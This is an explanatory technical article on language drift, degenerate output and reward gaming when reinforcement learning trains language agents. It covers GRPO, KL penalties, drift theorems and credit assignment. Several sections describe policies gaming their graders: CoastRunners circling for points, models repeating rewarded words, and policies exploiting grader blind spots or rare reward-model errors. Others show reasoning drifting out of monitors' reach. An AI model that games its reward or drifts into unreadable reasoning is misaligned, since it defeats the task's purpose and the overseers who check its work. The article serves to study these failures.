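# Off-task drift and degenerate outputs in reinforcement learning of language agents

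## What drift and degenerate output look like, and how RL trains a language agent

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by scoring what it does and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. AI developers apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after those models have learned to write from large amounts of human text. Much of this training now aims to produce language agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, writing out their reasoning, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and then giving an answer. The scores usually rise during training, but sometimes the text becomes strange even as they rise.

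A model's reasoning can include irrelevant text. METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI models, found the phrase "Ear illusions" on its own in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, a few lines above "Now final code steps". Sullivan and Koller's *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) includes the excerpt. A model can also mix languages. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes combined English and Chinese in one stretch of reasoning.

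A collapsed style is milder still. The model uses the same few phrases whatever the subject. Users of Anthropic's Claude models call one such style "Claudish", which turns "Only owners can merge" into "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." The goblins that a later section traces to a grader are another example. A model can also get stuck in a loop, repeating the same words. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) rewarded the small model GPT-2 for any text containing the word "WikiLeaks", and it produced sentences that got stuck repeating "committee chair committee chair committee chair".

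Some degenerate outputs are malformed tool calls. An agent calls a tool by writing a short structured record, with the tool's name and inputs set out in brackets and quotation marks. An ordinary program then reads the record and runs the tool. If the agent leaves off the closing bracket or names a tool that does not exist, the program cannot run the call, even if a person could guess what it was for.

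### The training loop

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it and repeats. RL researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. We can treat the policy as a probability distribution over whole texts, and training moves probability from some texts to others. The *entropy* of that distribution, $-\sum_x \pi(x)\log \pi(x)$, measures how widely probability is spread across texts. When entropy is low, the policy writes nearly the same thing every time.

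DeepSeek published its training settings for R1-Zero, so the model makes a good example. Each training step began with 32 prompts from mathematics, coding and logic. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 complete attempts, or *rollouts*, of up to 32,768 tokens each (65,536 late in training). Each rollout contained a *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, followed by the answer. An agent's rollout also contains its tool calls and their results.

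The *grader* then gave each rollout a number. DeepSeek's grader used two equally weighted rules. One compared the final answer with the known answer, or ran the submitted code against test cases. The other checked that the reasoning was between the right tags. Neither rule checked the content of the reasoning. Training on automatic checks of answers is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). In other setups, the grader may be a neural network that predicts human preferences, or another language model. DeepSeek did not use neural graders for its reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large runs.

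Next comes the *advantage*, a measure of how much better a rollout did than its rivals. R1-Zero used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group, 16 in this case. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a second network to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need that network. The advantage is a single number for the whole rollout, so a correct answer raises the probability of every token that came before it, useful or not. A later section works through the arithmetic.

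The update itself adjusts the policy's internal weights to increase, on average over the rollouts $o_i$ for each prompt $q$,

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is a rollout's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The two probabilities can differ because DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches, updating the policy on each batch in turn. Clipping removes the gain from raising a good rollout's ratio above a band around 1 or lowering a bad rollout's ratio below it, which limits how far a single batch moves the policy.

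The last term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over texts that the policy writes, so it grows when the policy favours texts that are improbable under a reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps in a run of 10,400 steps. With these settings, the penalty can slow the policy's movement, but it cannot hold the policy near its starting point.

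Some teams drop the term. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a tool-using agent on mathematics, leaves it out to encourage exploration, following DAPO, a revision of GRPO. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), also about mathematics with tools, omits it too, but *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) keeps it in its statement of the algorithm. Readers therefore can't tell from the name GRPO alone whether anything in the training kept the model's language from drifting.

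Supervised fine-tuning, the other common way of adapting a model, uses examples instead of scores. Someone supplies a complete text, including the reasoning if the model is to learn reasoning, and training raises the probability of each token given the ones before it. In RLVR, the policy writes its own training text and a grader scores it. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its outputs also mixed languages and were hard to read, and for its next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company went back to supplying examples first.

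### Drift, degeneration and deliberate gaming

*Drift* means that the text's wording, or what its words mean, moves away from ordinary human usage. *Degeneration* means that the text no longer informs a reader, makes an argument or runs a tool. *Deliberate gaming* is behaviour aimed at the score itself, against the purpose of the task.

R1-Zero's language mixing is drift without obvious degeneration, since its answers kept improving. Whether it even counts as drift is debatable, since Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people also switch languages as they talk. A missing bracket in a tool call is the reverse case, because it barely changes the text but stops the call from working at all.

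An agent can game its reward without using language. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an RL agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without needing to finish the race. "Deliberate" here describes the purpose the behaviour serves and does not require the agent to have had anything like a plan.

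One behaviour can fall into more than one of these categories. Korbak and colleagues also rewarded GPT-2 for using the word "amazing", and got samples such as "amazing so amazing haha amazing as amazing and this amazing product". This is drift, and for any reader who wanted information it is also degeneration. It seems to be gaming too, since the samples satisfied the rule but not the unstated wish for normal prose. But the reward was 1 for any text containing the word, so repeating it added no reward. Much of the repetition looks more like a side effect of a crude update than a way of getting more reward. Researchers draw the line in different places. Sullivan and Koller exclude repetition under a sentiment reward from their study of drift because they consider it closer to reward hacking, their term for gaming.

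### The record before 2023

RL researchers ran into these problems years before reasoning models. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small networks to negotiate in English over books, hats and balls. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, then practised negotiating for points against a model of the same kind. The paper reports, in a single sentence, that updating both models led to "divergence from human language". The team therefore froze one model and gave the other one supervised update after every four RL updates. The garbled bot conversation that newspapers circulated in summer 2017 is not in the paper.

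Some oddities are subtler. The goal-trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the simulated partner than on people. The version that also planned ahead often opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed its human partners. The English was fine, but the phrases no longer had their ordinary meaning. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the models used them to get an offer accepted, because in the human dialogues such phrases usually came at the end, when the other side rarely went on bargaining.

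By 2020, researchers called this problem language drift. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) described dialogue agents that "slowly lose syntactic and semantic properties of language" when developers tune them only for task completion. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) had already reported repetitive wording after reward-only training in a translation game. Adding a score for natural-sounding text improved the syntax somewhat but did not preserve the meaning.

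The clearest measurements come from Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. They used a referential game in which a speaker network describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick the right one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Most of the speakers had learned English from image captions, and some then trained on the listener's success. The researchers tested each speaker on difficult pairs of images, both with the listener network that had learned alongside it and with people.

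| Speaker's training | Success with its partner network | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then RL without a KL penalty | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then RL with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| RL only, no captions | 98% | 50% |

RL without the penalty improved the speaker's score with its partner but made the speaker much worse at talking to humans. One of its descriptions began "it is camping camping" and continued similarly. Adding the penalty recovered less than half of the performance lost with humans.

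Lazaridou and colleagues distinguished structural drift, where grammar breaks down, from semantic drift, where words change their reference. One speaker, for example, wrote "tree" for the ground. In a further experiment, they found a third kind, pragmatic drift, which a grammar check would not catch. The speaker could only choose among captions that people had written, so its English was always correct. For one pair of images it chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both, so a human could only guess between them. The trained listener picked the right image because the two networks had settled on a private meaning for the sentence.

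Learned graders caused similar problems. Korbak and colleagues rewarded GPT-2 when a sentiment classifier labeled its text positive. The share of positive samples rose from 17% to 100%, but a diversity measure, which falls as words repeat within a sample, dropped from 0.86 to 0.27. With a KL penalty, the share reached 98% and diversity stayed at 0.85, which is strong evidence that the penalty helps, at least at this scale. When they rewarded negative sentiment without a penalty, the policy moved nearly as far from the original model, but diversity within samples fell only to 0.83. Distance from the original model therefore does not by itself determine whether text becomes repetitive.

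*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug at OpenAI that flipped the sign of the reward. This would ordinarily have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language with the sentiment reversed. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) lists further cases of degeneration in translation, summarisation, story writing, video captioning and code.

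All these systems were far smaller than today's. The negotiators and the caption speakers were small recurrent networks, an older design. The GPT-2 model in the sentiment experiment had 117 million parameters and wrote 40 tokens at a time. The models that Sullivan and Koller trained in 2026 have roughly ten times as many parameters, and even those they acknowledge are small. The early systems were also graded by partner networks, classifiers and word checks instead of tests for a correct answer. This early work shows that training on reward can wreck a model's language, but it gives no estimate of how often that happens to a large model under RLVR.

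It also doesn't settle the cause. Four explanations recur in the later literature, each concerning a different part of the training loop. The first is weak KL regularization. With $\beta$ tiny or absent, little pulls the text back towards ordinary usage. The second is entropy, which can fall until the policy uses only a few phrases or rise until its text becomes incoherent. (In the second RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, the company lowered the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, from 1 to 0.7 because higher values led to incoherent text.) The third is blind spots in the grader, which would explain odd text that the score ignores or mistakenly favours. The fourth is coarse credit assignment, meaning that training doesn't precisely identify which parts of a long rollout contributed to its result. A single training run can fit several of these explanations.

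## What theory says about outcome rewards and KL penalties

Weak KL regularization is the easiest of the four explanations to study mathematically, because the reward and the penalty both have exact formulas. We can use them to calculate how much a policy's language could change if the reward depended only on the final answer, and how much of that change a penalty would prevent.

### Three theorems on language drift

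Sullivan and Koller define the language drift of a model $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $P$ represents human language, meaning the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write in response to a prompt $x$. Nobody can compute $P$, so the proofs treat it as a fixed unknown. The measure is the average, over texts drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of each text's probability under $P$ divided by its probability under the model. It is zero if the model matches $P$ exactly, and infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything that people sometimes write.

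The proofs use abstract definitions of training. An RLVR run is any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, where a correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. This definition doesn't include a KL penalty. A supervised fine-tuning run is any sequence of models that never gets worse at predicting the dataset. The proofs also assume that people, the dataset and every model assign at least a tiny probability to every possible text up to some maximum length.

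Sullivan and Koller prove that drift under RLVR has no upper limit (Theorem 1). They construct a model that, for each prompt, always writes the chain of thought people are least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to be correct. They then mix this model into the starting model in increasing proportions. The reward never falls, because the constructed model gives the best possible answers. The probability of every other chain of thought shrinks towards zero, so drift grows without limit.

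The construction would work just as well with a dull, readable chain of thought, because it only requires that the model stop writing everything else. It proves that an outcome reward would not prevent a model from ending up in that state. Because it involves no training algorithm, it leaves open whether gradient updates would ever take the model there. Sullivan and Koller write that RLVR allows drift but "does not in itself cause" it.

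Theorem 2 puts a finite limit on drift under supervised fine-tuning. The proof splits the distance from human language to the model into two parts. The first, the distance from human language to the dataset, is constant. The second depends on the distance from the dataset to the model, which cannot exceed its starting value because the model never gets worse at predicting the dataset.

That limit can be enormous, though, because it scales with the largest ratio, over all texts, between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the dataset. If each token of a 1,000-token text is twice as probable in human language as in the dataset, the largest ratio is at least $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$. The theorem also doesn't require the dataset to be good English. A model fine-tuned on gibberish would learn gibberish, and its drift would still be finite. Sullivan and Koller accept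 that a particular fine-tuning run may drift further than an RLVR run on the same task. The real difference between the two methods is that supervised fine-tuning scores every token of the reasoning, while an outcome reward scores none of them.

According to Theorem 3, for any finite cap on drift, a looser cap would allow a higher expected reward. The proof starts from the best possible policy, which always gives the answer most likely to be correct. Its drift is infinite because it never gives the other answers that people sometimes give. Any policy under a finite cap is therefore worse than this one, and mixing in a little of the best policy raises its expected reward. If the original policy already had the highest expected reward possible under the cap, the mixture must exceed the cap.

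The theorem doesn't support Sullivan and Koller's suggestion that developers must give up performance to keep frontier models' chains of thought readable.

### Why a correct answer counts as drift

Suppose people answer a certain question correctly 90% of the time. A model writes exactly as they do, with the same fluent English reasoning behind its right answers and the same behind its wrong ones, but it is wrong only once in a million attempts. Its drift is

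$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.999999} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.000001} \approx 1.06$$

Each further thousandfold cut in the error rate adds about 0.69 to the drift. As the error rate approaches zero, the drift tends to infinity, even if the model never produces an odd word. The drift also tends to infinity as a model converges on giving the same fluent, correct English answer every time.

A model that writes like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half gives every human text at least half the probability it has among people, so its drift is at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. By this measure, it is closer to human language than the careful model with perfect prose.

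So the theorem concerns narrowness at least as much as illegibility. The proof works because the best policy never gives a wrong answer, and it would also work for a model that everyone could read easily. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift may be entirely in the answers, with the chains of thought unchanged, but they reply that this is still drift. They argue that on a problem people usually get wrong, a model with human-like reasoning and correct answers would be writing bad arguments followed by good answers, so its words could no longer mean what they normally mean.

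That is a fair point about a model that copies people's mistakes, but the model could also write, in ordinary English, the correct argument that only a few people would have found. This argument is improbable under $P$ because it is rare, but a reader could still follow it. Anyone monitoring a model cares whether people can read its output, which $P$ doesn't measure because it describes what people write.

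The theorem also does not show how much reward is lost by capping drift. In the example above, a cap of 1.06 leads to one wrong answer in a million. Sullivan and Koller do not establish how steeply reward rises with drift, and they expect a small amount of drift to be enough on some tasks. They have not tested Theorem 3 by experiment, though they plan to. As evidence, they cite DeepSeek's finding that a penalty on language mixing reduced performance somewhat, which a later section examines.

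### What a KL penalty does

Theorem 1 leaves out the KL penalty, and the picture changes when we put it back. For a single prompt, with $y$ standing for a whole response, the penalized objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}$$

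The numerator is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1. Call its sum $Z$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term of $J$ does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward and rescales them to sum to one.

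In their 2022 paper on KL penalties, Korbak and colleagues interpret this formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same for human preferences and verifiable rewards, since only the source of $r$ differs.

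If a phrase appears in 1% of the reference model's responses and the grader happens to give 0.1 extra to responses containing it, the exponential multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e^{0.1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.05$ this factor is $e^2$, about 7.4, and the phrase rises to about 7% of responses. At $\beta = 0.02$ it is $e^5$, about 148, and the phrase rises to about 60%.

| Phrase in the reference model | Extra reward | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
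|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 responses | none | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 responses | 0.1 | 7% | 60% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million responses | 0.1 | 0.0007% | 0.015% | 2.2% | nearly 100% |

The KL penalty only weakly discourages small habits because it depends on how improbable a response is under the reference model, and a phrase the model already uses occasionally is not very improbable. Raising the phrase's share from 1% of responses to all of them adds a penalty of $\beta \ln 100$, or about $4.6\beta$, however long the responses are. At $\beta = 0.02$ the penalty is 0.09, slightly less than the extra reward for the phrase. As a rule of thumb, a phrase with original share $p$ appears in more than half of responses once its extra reward exceeds $\beta \ln(1/p)$. At DeepSeek-R1-Zero's $\beta$ of 0.001, a phrase that originally appeared in one in a million responses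 would need an extra reward of only 0.014.

Word salad incurs a far larger penalty. A fixed string of 100 random words, each with a 1-in-22,000 chance under the reference model, has a probability of about $e^{-1000}$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty for always writing it would be 50, which rules it out because a correct answer earns only 1. At $\beta = 0.001$ the penalty is 1, which the reward would offset only if the string somehow turned a certain failure into a certain success.

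If the grader ignores a phrase that starts out in 1% of responses, and the phrase is equally common in right and wrong ones, it stays at 1% at the optimum for every value of $\beta$. If it is more common in right responses, it will rise, but with a right-or-wrong reward it can never exceed its share among the correct responses. So a weak penalty alone cannot explain why useless text multiplies during training. Either the grader gives higher scores to responses that contain the text, or the updates miss the optimum. The next section covers one way the updates miss it.

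The formula also limits the drift that Theorem 1 leaves unlimited. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\pi^*$ never makes a text more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times less probable than the reference model does, so the drift measure rises by at most $1/\beta$ above the reference model's own drift. This limit is 20 at $\beta = 0.05$. At $\beta = 0.001$ it is 1,000, which barely restrains drift.

The drift measure averages over what people write, while the penalty averages over what the model writes, so the two compute KL divergence in opposite directions. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the usual training penalty is large when the new model often writes text that is improbable under the reference model, and the opposite direction is large when the new model gives low probability to text that is likely under the reference model. The training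 penalty is therefore better for detecting nonsense. If the half-gibberish model above always used the same random string for its gibberish, its penalty relative to human language would be about 500, while its drift would be at most 0.69.

The KL penalty does little for variety. Two correct responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, so a stock phrasing that was ten times as common as an alternative stays that way. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, weak regularization and equal verifiable rewards tend to make the target distribution itself concentrated. A later section discusses whether regularization can cause reasoning templates.

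### Rare but huge grading errors

Learned reward models can make larger errors than a bonus of 0.1. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a KL penalty still protects against these errors depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. The paper proves that when the rewards of the reference model's responses are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

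When scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average reward with little KL divergence from the reference model by occasionally producing responses with extremely high scores. Suppose the reference model's chance of scoring above $t$ is $1/t^2$. A policy could copy the reference model except in one response per thousand, where it writes something that scores above 10,000. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.01. If the policy instead deviates in one response per 100,000 and scores above a million each time, the average reward rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. If the extreme scores are grading errors, the responses are no better despite the higher reward.

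If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, this problem does not arise, and weakening the penalty leads to better and better responses. Kwa and colleagues therefore examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of random and generated texts, and found that they looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for token strings that one of the models would score too highly. A policy that used the best of these strings in 1% of its responses would increase its KL divergence by 13 and its score by only a few hundredths of a point. These results are reassuring, though Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption probably fails in practice. Their proof shows only that policies that exploit the reward errors exist, and training might not find them.

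A bounded reward rules out this kind of catastrophe, and the typical RLVR reward is bounded because it is either 0 or 1. The result therefore matters mainly for runs that include a learned reward model with unbounded scores. Under RLVR, small, frequent grading errors are the more likely problem, and a weak KL penalty doesn't stop the policy from exploiting them.

### Staying close without a penalty

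Drift might stay small even without a penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that RL on a model's own samples tends towards solutions near its starting point. If we draw many responses from a model and keep only the correct ones, the resulting distribution earns full reward. Of all the distributions that do, it is the closest to the original in KL divergence, because it keeps the correct responses in their original proportions. RL does something similar in small steps, sampling from the current policy and reweighting the samples by reward. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that it converges to the nearest policy with full reward under idealized conditions, including a right-or-wrong reward and a convex family of policies.

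Supervised fine-tuning has no such tendency, since it pulls the model towards whatever the dataset contains. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings, using either GRPO with no KL penalty or supervised fine-tuning. The RL models learned the new tasks and kept nearly all their earlier skills on benchmarks of knowledge, instruction-following and coding. The fine-tuned models lost more of those skills the better they became at the new task. How much a model forgot depended largely on its KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task. A simple curve relating the two explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

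They then tested which feature of RL kept the model close to the base model. On the science questions they added one method that trains only on the model's own correct answers, and another that trains on right and wrong answers from other sources. The model trained on its own answers stayed close to the base model, as it did with GRPO, while the one trained on outside answers moved away, as it did with supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that sampling from the model itself kept it close, and that also training against wrong answers made little difference.

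This is consistent with Theorem 1, because the reward can allow unlimited drift even if RL usually finds a solution close to the base model. Sullivan and Koller, who compare their drift measure to the one in *RL's Razor*, add that even the nearest solution may be far away if the base model cannot already do the task. They predict that drift appears mainly on tasks that are new to the model, and a later section covers their experiments.

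The GPT-2 runs that rewarded the word "amazing" are a reason to be cautious about the convergence theorem. The nearest policy with full reward would have produced ordinary GPT-2 prose that contained the word, but the trained model repeated the word over and over.

Outcome rewards can make a policy collapse onto one of several correct responses, partly because plain gradient steps don't preserve the proportions between them. For example, a policy with one adjustable score per response might give two correct responses probabilities of 60% and 30% and a wrong one 10%. The gradient raises each correct response's score in proportion to its current probability, so the more common one's score rises twice as fast and the gap between them widens. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this kind of collapse to the goal of maximizing expected reward.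 On that account, a KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse, and developers have to tune it carefully.

Shenfeld and colleagues note that they did not test frontier-scale models or training on samples from an outdated copy of the policy. Their benchmarks also measure skills, so a model could pass them all and still write a chain of thought that nobody can follow.

### KL settings in current recipes

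Training code has to estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens, and the usual estimate in GRPO does not lead to the optimum derived above. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) explains why. Let $u_t$ be the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. GRPO adds $u_t - 1 - \log u_t$ to the quantity it minimizes. This expression averages to the correct KL divergence but has the wrong gradient. In effect, it minimizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction, one token at a time. The policy is then penalized for abandoning the reference model's likely next tokens, but much less for adding an unlikely one. GRPO's penalty therefore shares some of the drift measure's insensitivity to gibberish.

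Shah and colleagues compared versions of the penalty by training Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Training was stable with GRPO's version. Subtracting a plain log-ratio from the reward, which does give the correct gradient, worked better. At $\beta = 0.05$, it improved the Qwen model's accuracy on unfamiliar science questions by a relative 19%. Moving GRPO's estimate from the loss into the reward made training collapse partly or completely at every value of $\beta$ they tried. With the two stable versions, accuracy fell as $\beta$ increased. When rollouts came from outdated copies of the policy, the penalty stabilized runs that were otherwise unstable. These results concern accuracy and don't show what happened to the models' language.

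A badly estimated KL penalty may even damage the text. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that when a sampled token has become far less probable under the policy than under the reference model, GRPO's KL estimate gives that token an enormous weight, and the resulting noisy updates build up and "degrade sample quality". DeepSeek corrected the estimate and kept the penalty, varying its strength by domain. For mathematics, it found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better. DeepSeek also rewards consistent language directly, so the KL term is not its only protection against drift.

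The usual justification for dropping the penalty comes from *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. They argue that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so there is no need to keep it close. This argument supports letting the reasoning change, but it doesn't distinguish new reasoning from new wording. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, calls removing the penalty common practice and reports no over-optimization or instability as a result.

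Some papers also omit the KL penalty for more practical reasons. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics questions, was trained on two GPUs, which could not hold a reference model in memory alongside the policy. *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for reasoning with tools, includes a KL term in its formula but sets the coefficient to 0.0. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a November study of agents that learn to leave a room, uses no penalty and no reference model. It also makes only one update per batch of attempts, so clipping never takes effect.

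Some agent training still uses the penalty. *Clearing the FoG* (October 2026) trains an agent to look up evidence in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. It sets $\beta$ to 0.03 and uses the supervised fine-tuned model as its reference. At that setting, by the formula, the phrase that adds 0.1 to the reward would rise from 1% to about 22% of responses.

Whether a KL penalty prevents language drift depends on its reference policy as well as its coefficient. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.04 for its GRPO baseline, but the reference is the policy that just generated the rollouts. Without this penalty, small models trained from scratch got worse over time when rewards were sparse. The penalty limits how far each update moves the policy, but it does not pull the policy back toward its starting point.

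A middle option is to reset the reference to the current policy at intervals, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), Moonshot also updated the reference when training Kimi K1.5 and K2. The convergence guarantee in that paper depends on such resets. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang et al. (2026) combined resets with a corrected KL term, and their method scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO on competition mathematics.

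Resetting the reference policy weakens the KL penalty's hold on language by a calculable amount. If each stage reaches its optimum, it multiplies an output's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before normalization, so $k$ stages produce the same policy as a single stage with a penalty of $\beta/k$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the rewarded phrase goes from 1% to 7% in the first stage, 36% in the second and 80% in the third, while a phrase with no effect on reward stays at 1%.

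*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared reference resets with a schedule that lowered $\beta$ to match them stage by stage. In practice, the schedule beat a constant $\beta$, but resets did better still. The proposed explanation is that a reset keeps the policy close to the region where the previous stage found good responses. A reset also carries over any verbal habits from that stage, since they are now part of the reference.

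## How one score for a long run reinforces irrelevant text

The KL penalty formulas describe the policy that training would reach if it could evaluate every possible response. In practice, a policy learns from a limited number of rollouts, each with one score for thousands of tokens.

### A group of four rollouts

Suppose a policy makes four attempts at a coding task, and the grader scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the GRPO advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. For an agent, this includes the tokens from all its turns, as Yin, Yin and colleagues point out in *Self-Credit* (2026), a Meta paper on search agents.

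Suppose the first rollout succeeded because the agent noticed a wrong file path, but it also contains a stray sentence about the weather. The text where the agent notices the path and the sentence about the weather both get +1. If another rollout fixed the same path and then failed for some other reason, the fix gets −1 in that rollout.

The update may even reinforce the stray sentence more strongly than the fix. A language model computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary and converts the logits to probabilities. When the policy writes a token that had probability $p$, the update changes that token's logit in proportion to $A(1-p)$, where $A$ is the advantage. With an advantage of +1, $A(1-p)$ is 0.01 for a token that had a 99% chance and 0.99 for a token that had a 1% chance. A sentence about the weather in the middle of a coding task has to start with an improbable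 token, while the policy may have been nearly certain of most tokens in the fix.

However, uniform credit alone does not make irrelevant text spread, because the same sentence can also appear in failed rollouts, where it gets −1. If the sentence has nothing to do with success, it is equally likely to appear in any of the four rollouts, so the average push on it is zero. Rollouts without the sentence also affect its probability, because raising the probability of one text lowers that of the others. These effects cancel when the policy had the same chance of writing the sentence each time, since the four advantages add up to zero.

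### Selection, chance and interference

Text spreads by *selection* when it is more common in successful rollouts than in failed ones, even if it doesn't cause the success. It may accompany a good strategy, or the grader may wrongly favour it. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022) shows the second case with learned reward functions. A few training examples with a spurious pattern were enough to make the reward function score that pattern highly, and after RL much of the output could contain it. In one run, the phrase "in accordance with" began to appear often.

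Text can also spread by chance. If the weather sentence is in two of the four rollouts, the probability that both succeeded is one in six, and so is the probability that both failed. Over many groups, the resulting updates form a random walk, and some of the thousands of irrelevant phrases will become more likely. The noise doesn't average out within a rollout either. As *S2T-RLHF* (2026) explains, a single score makes the advantages of all the tokens in a response highly correlated, often with the same sign, so the updates have high variance.

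We can estimate when selection outweighs chance. Suppose half of all rollouts succeed, but 55% of those containing a certain phrase do, so their average advantage is +0.1. If 10% of rollouts contain the phrase, selection contributes a push of 0.01 per rollout, and chance contributes a random push of about 0.3. The total push from selection grows in proportion to the number of rollouts, while the total from chance grows in proportion to its square root. If the phrase's frequency stays about the same, selection overtakes chance after roughly 900 rollouts, less than two training steps at DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 512 rollouts per step. For a phrase in one rollout in a thousand, it takes about 100,000 rollouts, or nearly 200 steps.

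Chance is therefore a better explanation for rare phrases and small runs than for a habit that is already common. If chance is the cause, repeating a run with new random seeds should reinforce different phrases, whereas a biased grader should tend to reinforce the same ones. A later section covers Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for analysing how training changes a trait.

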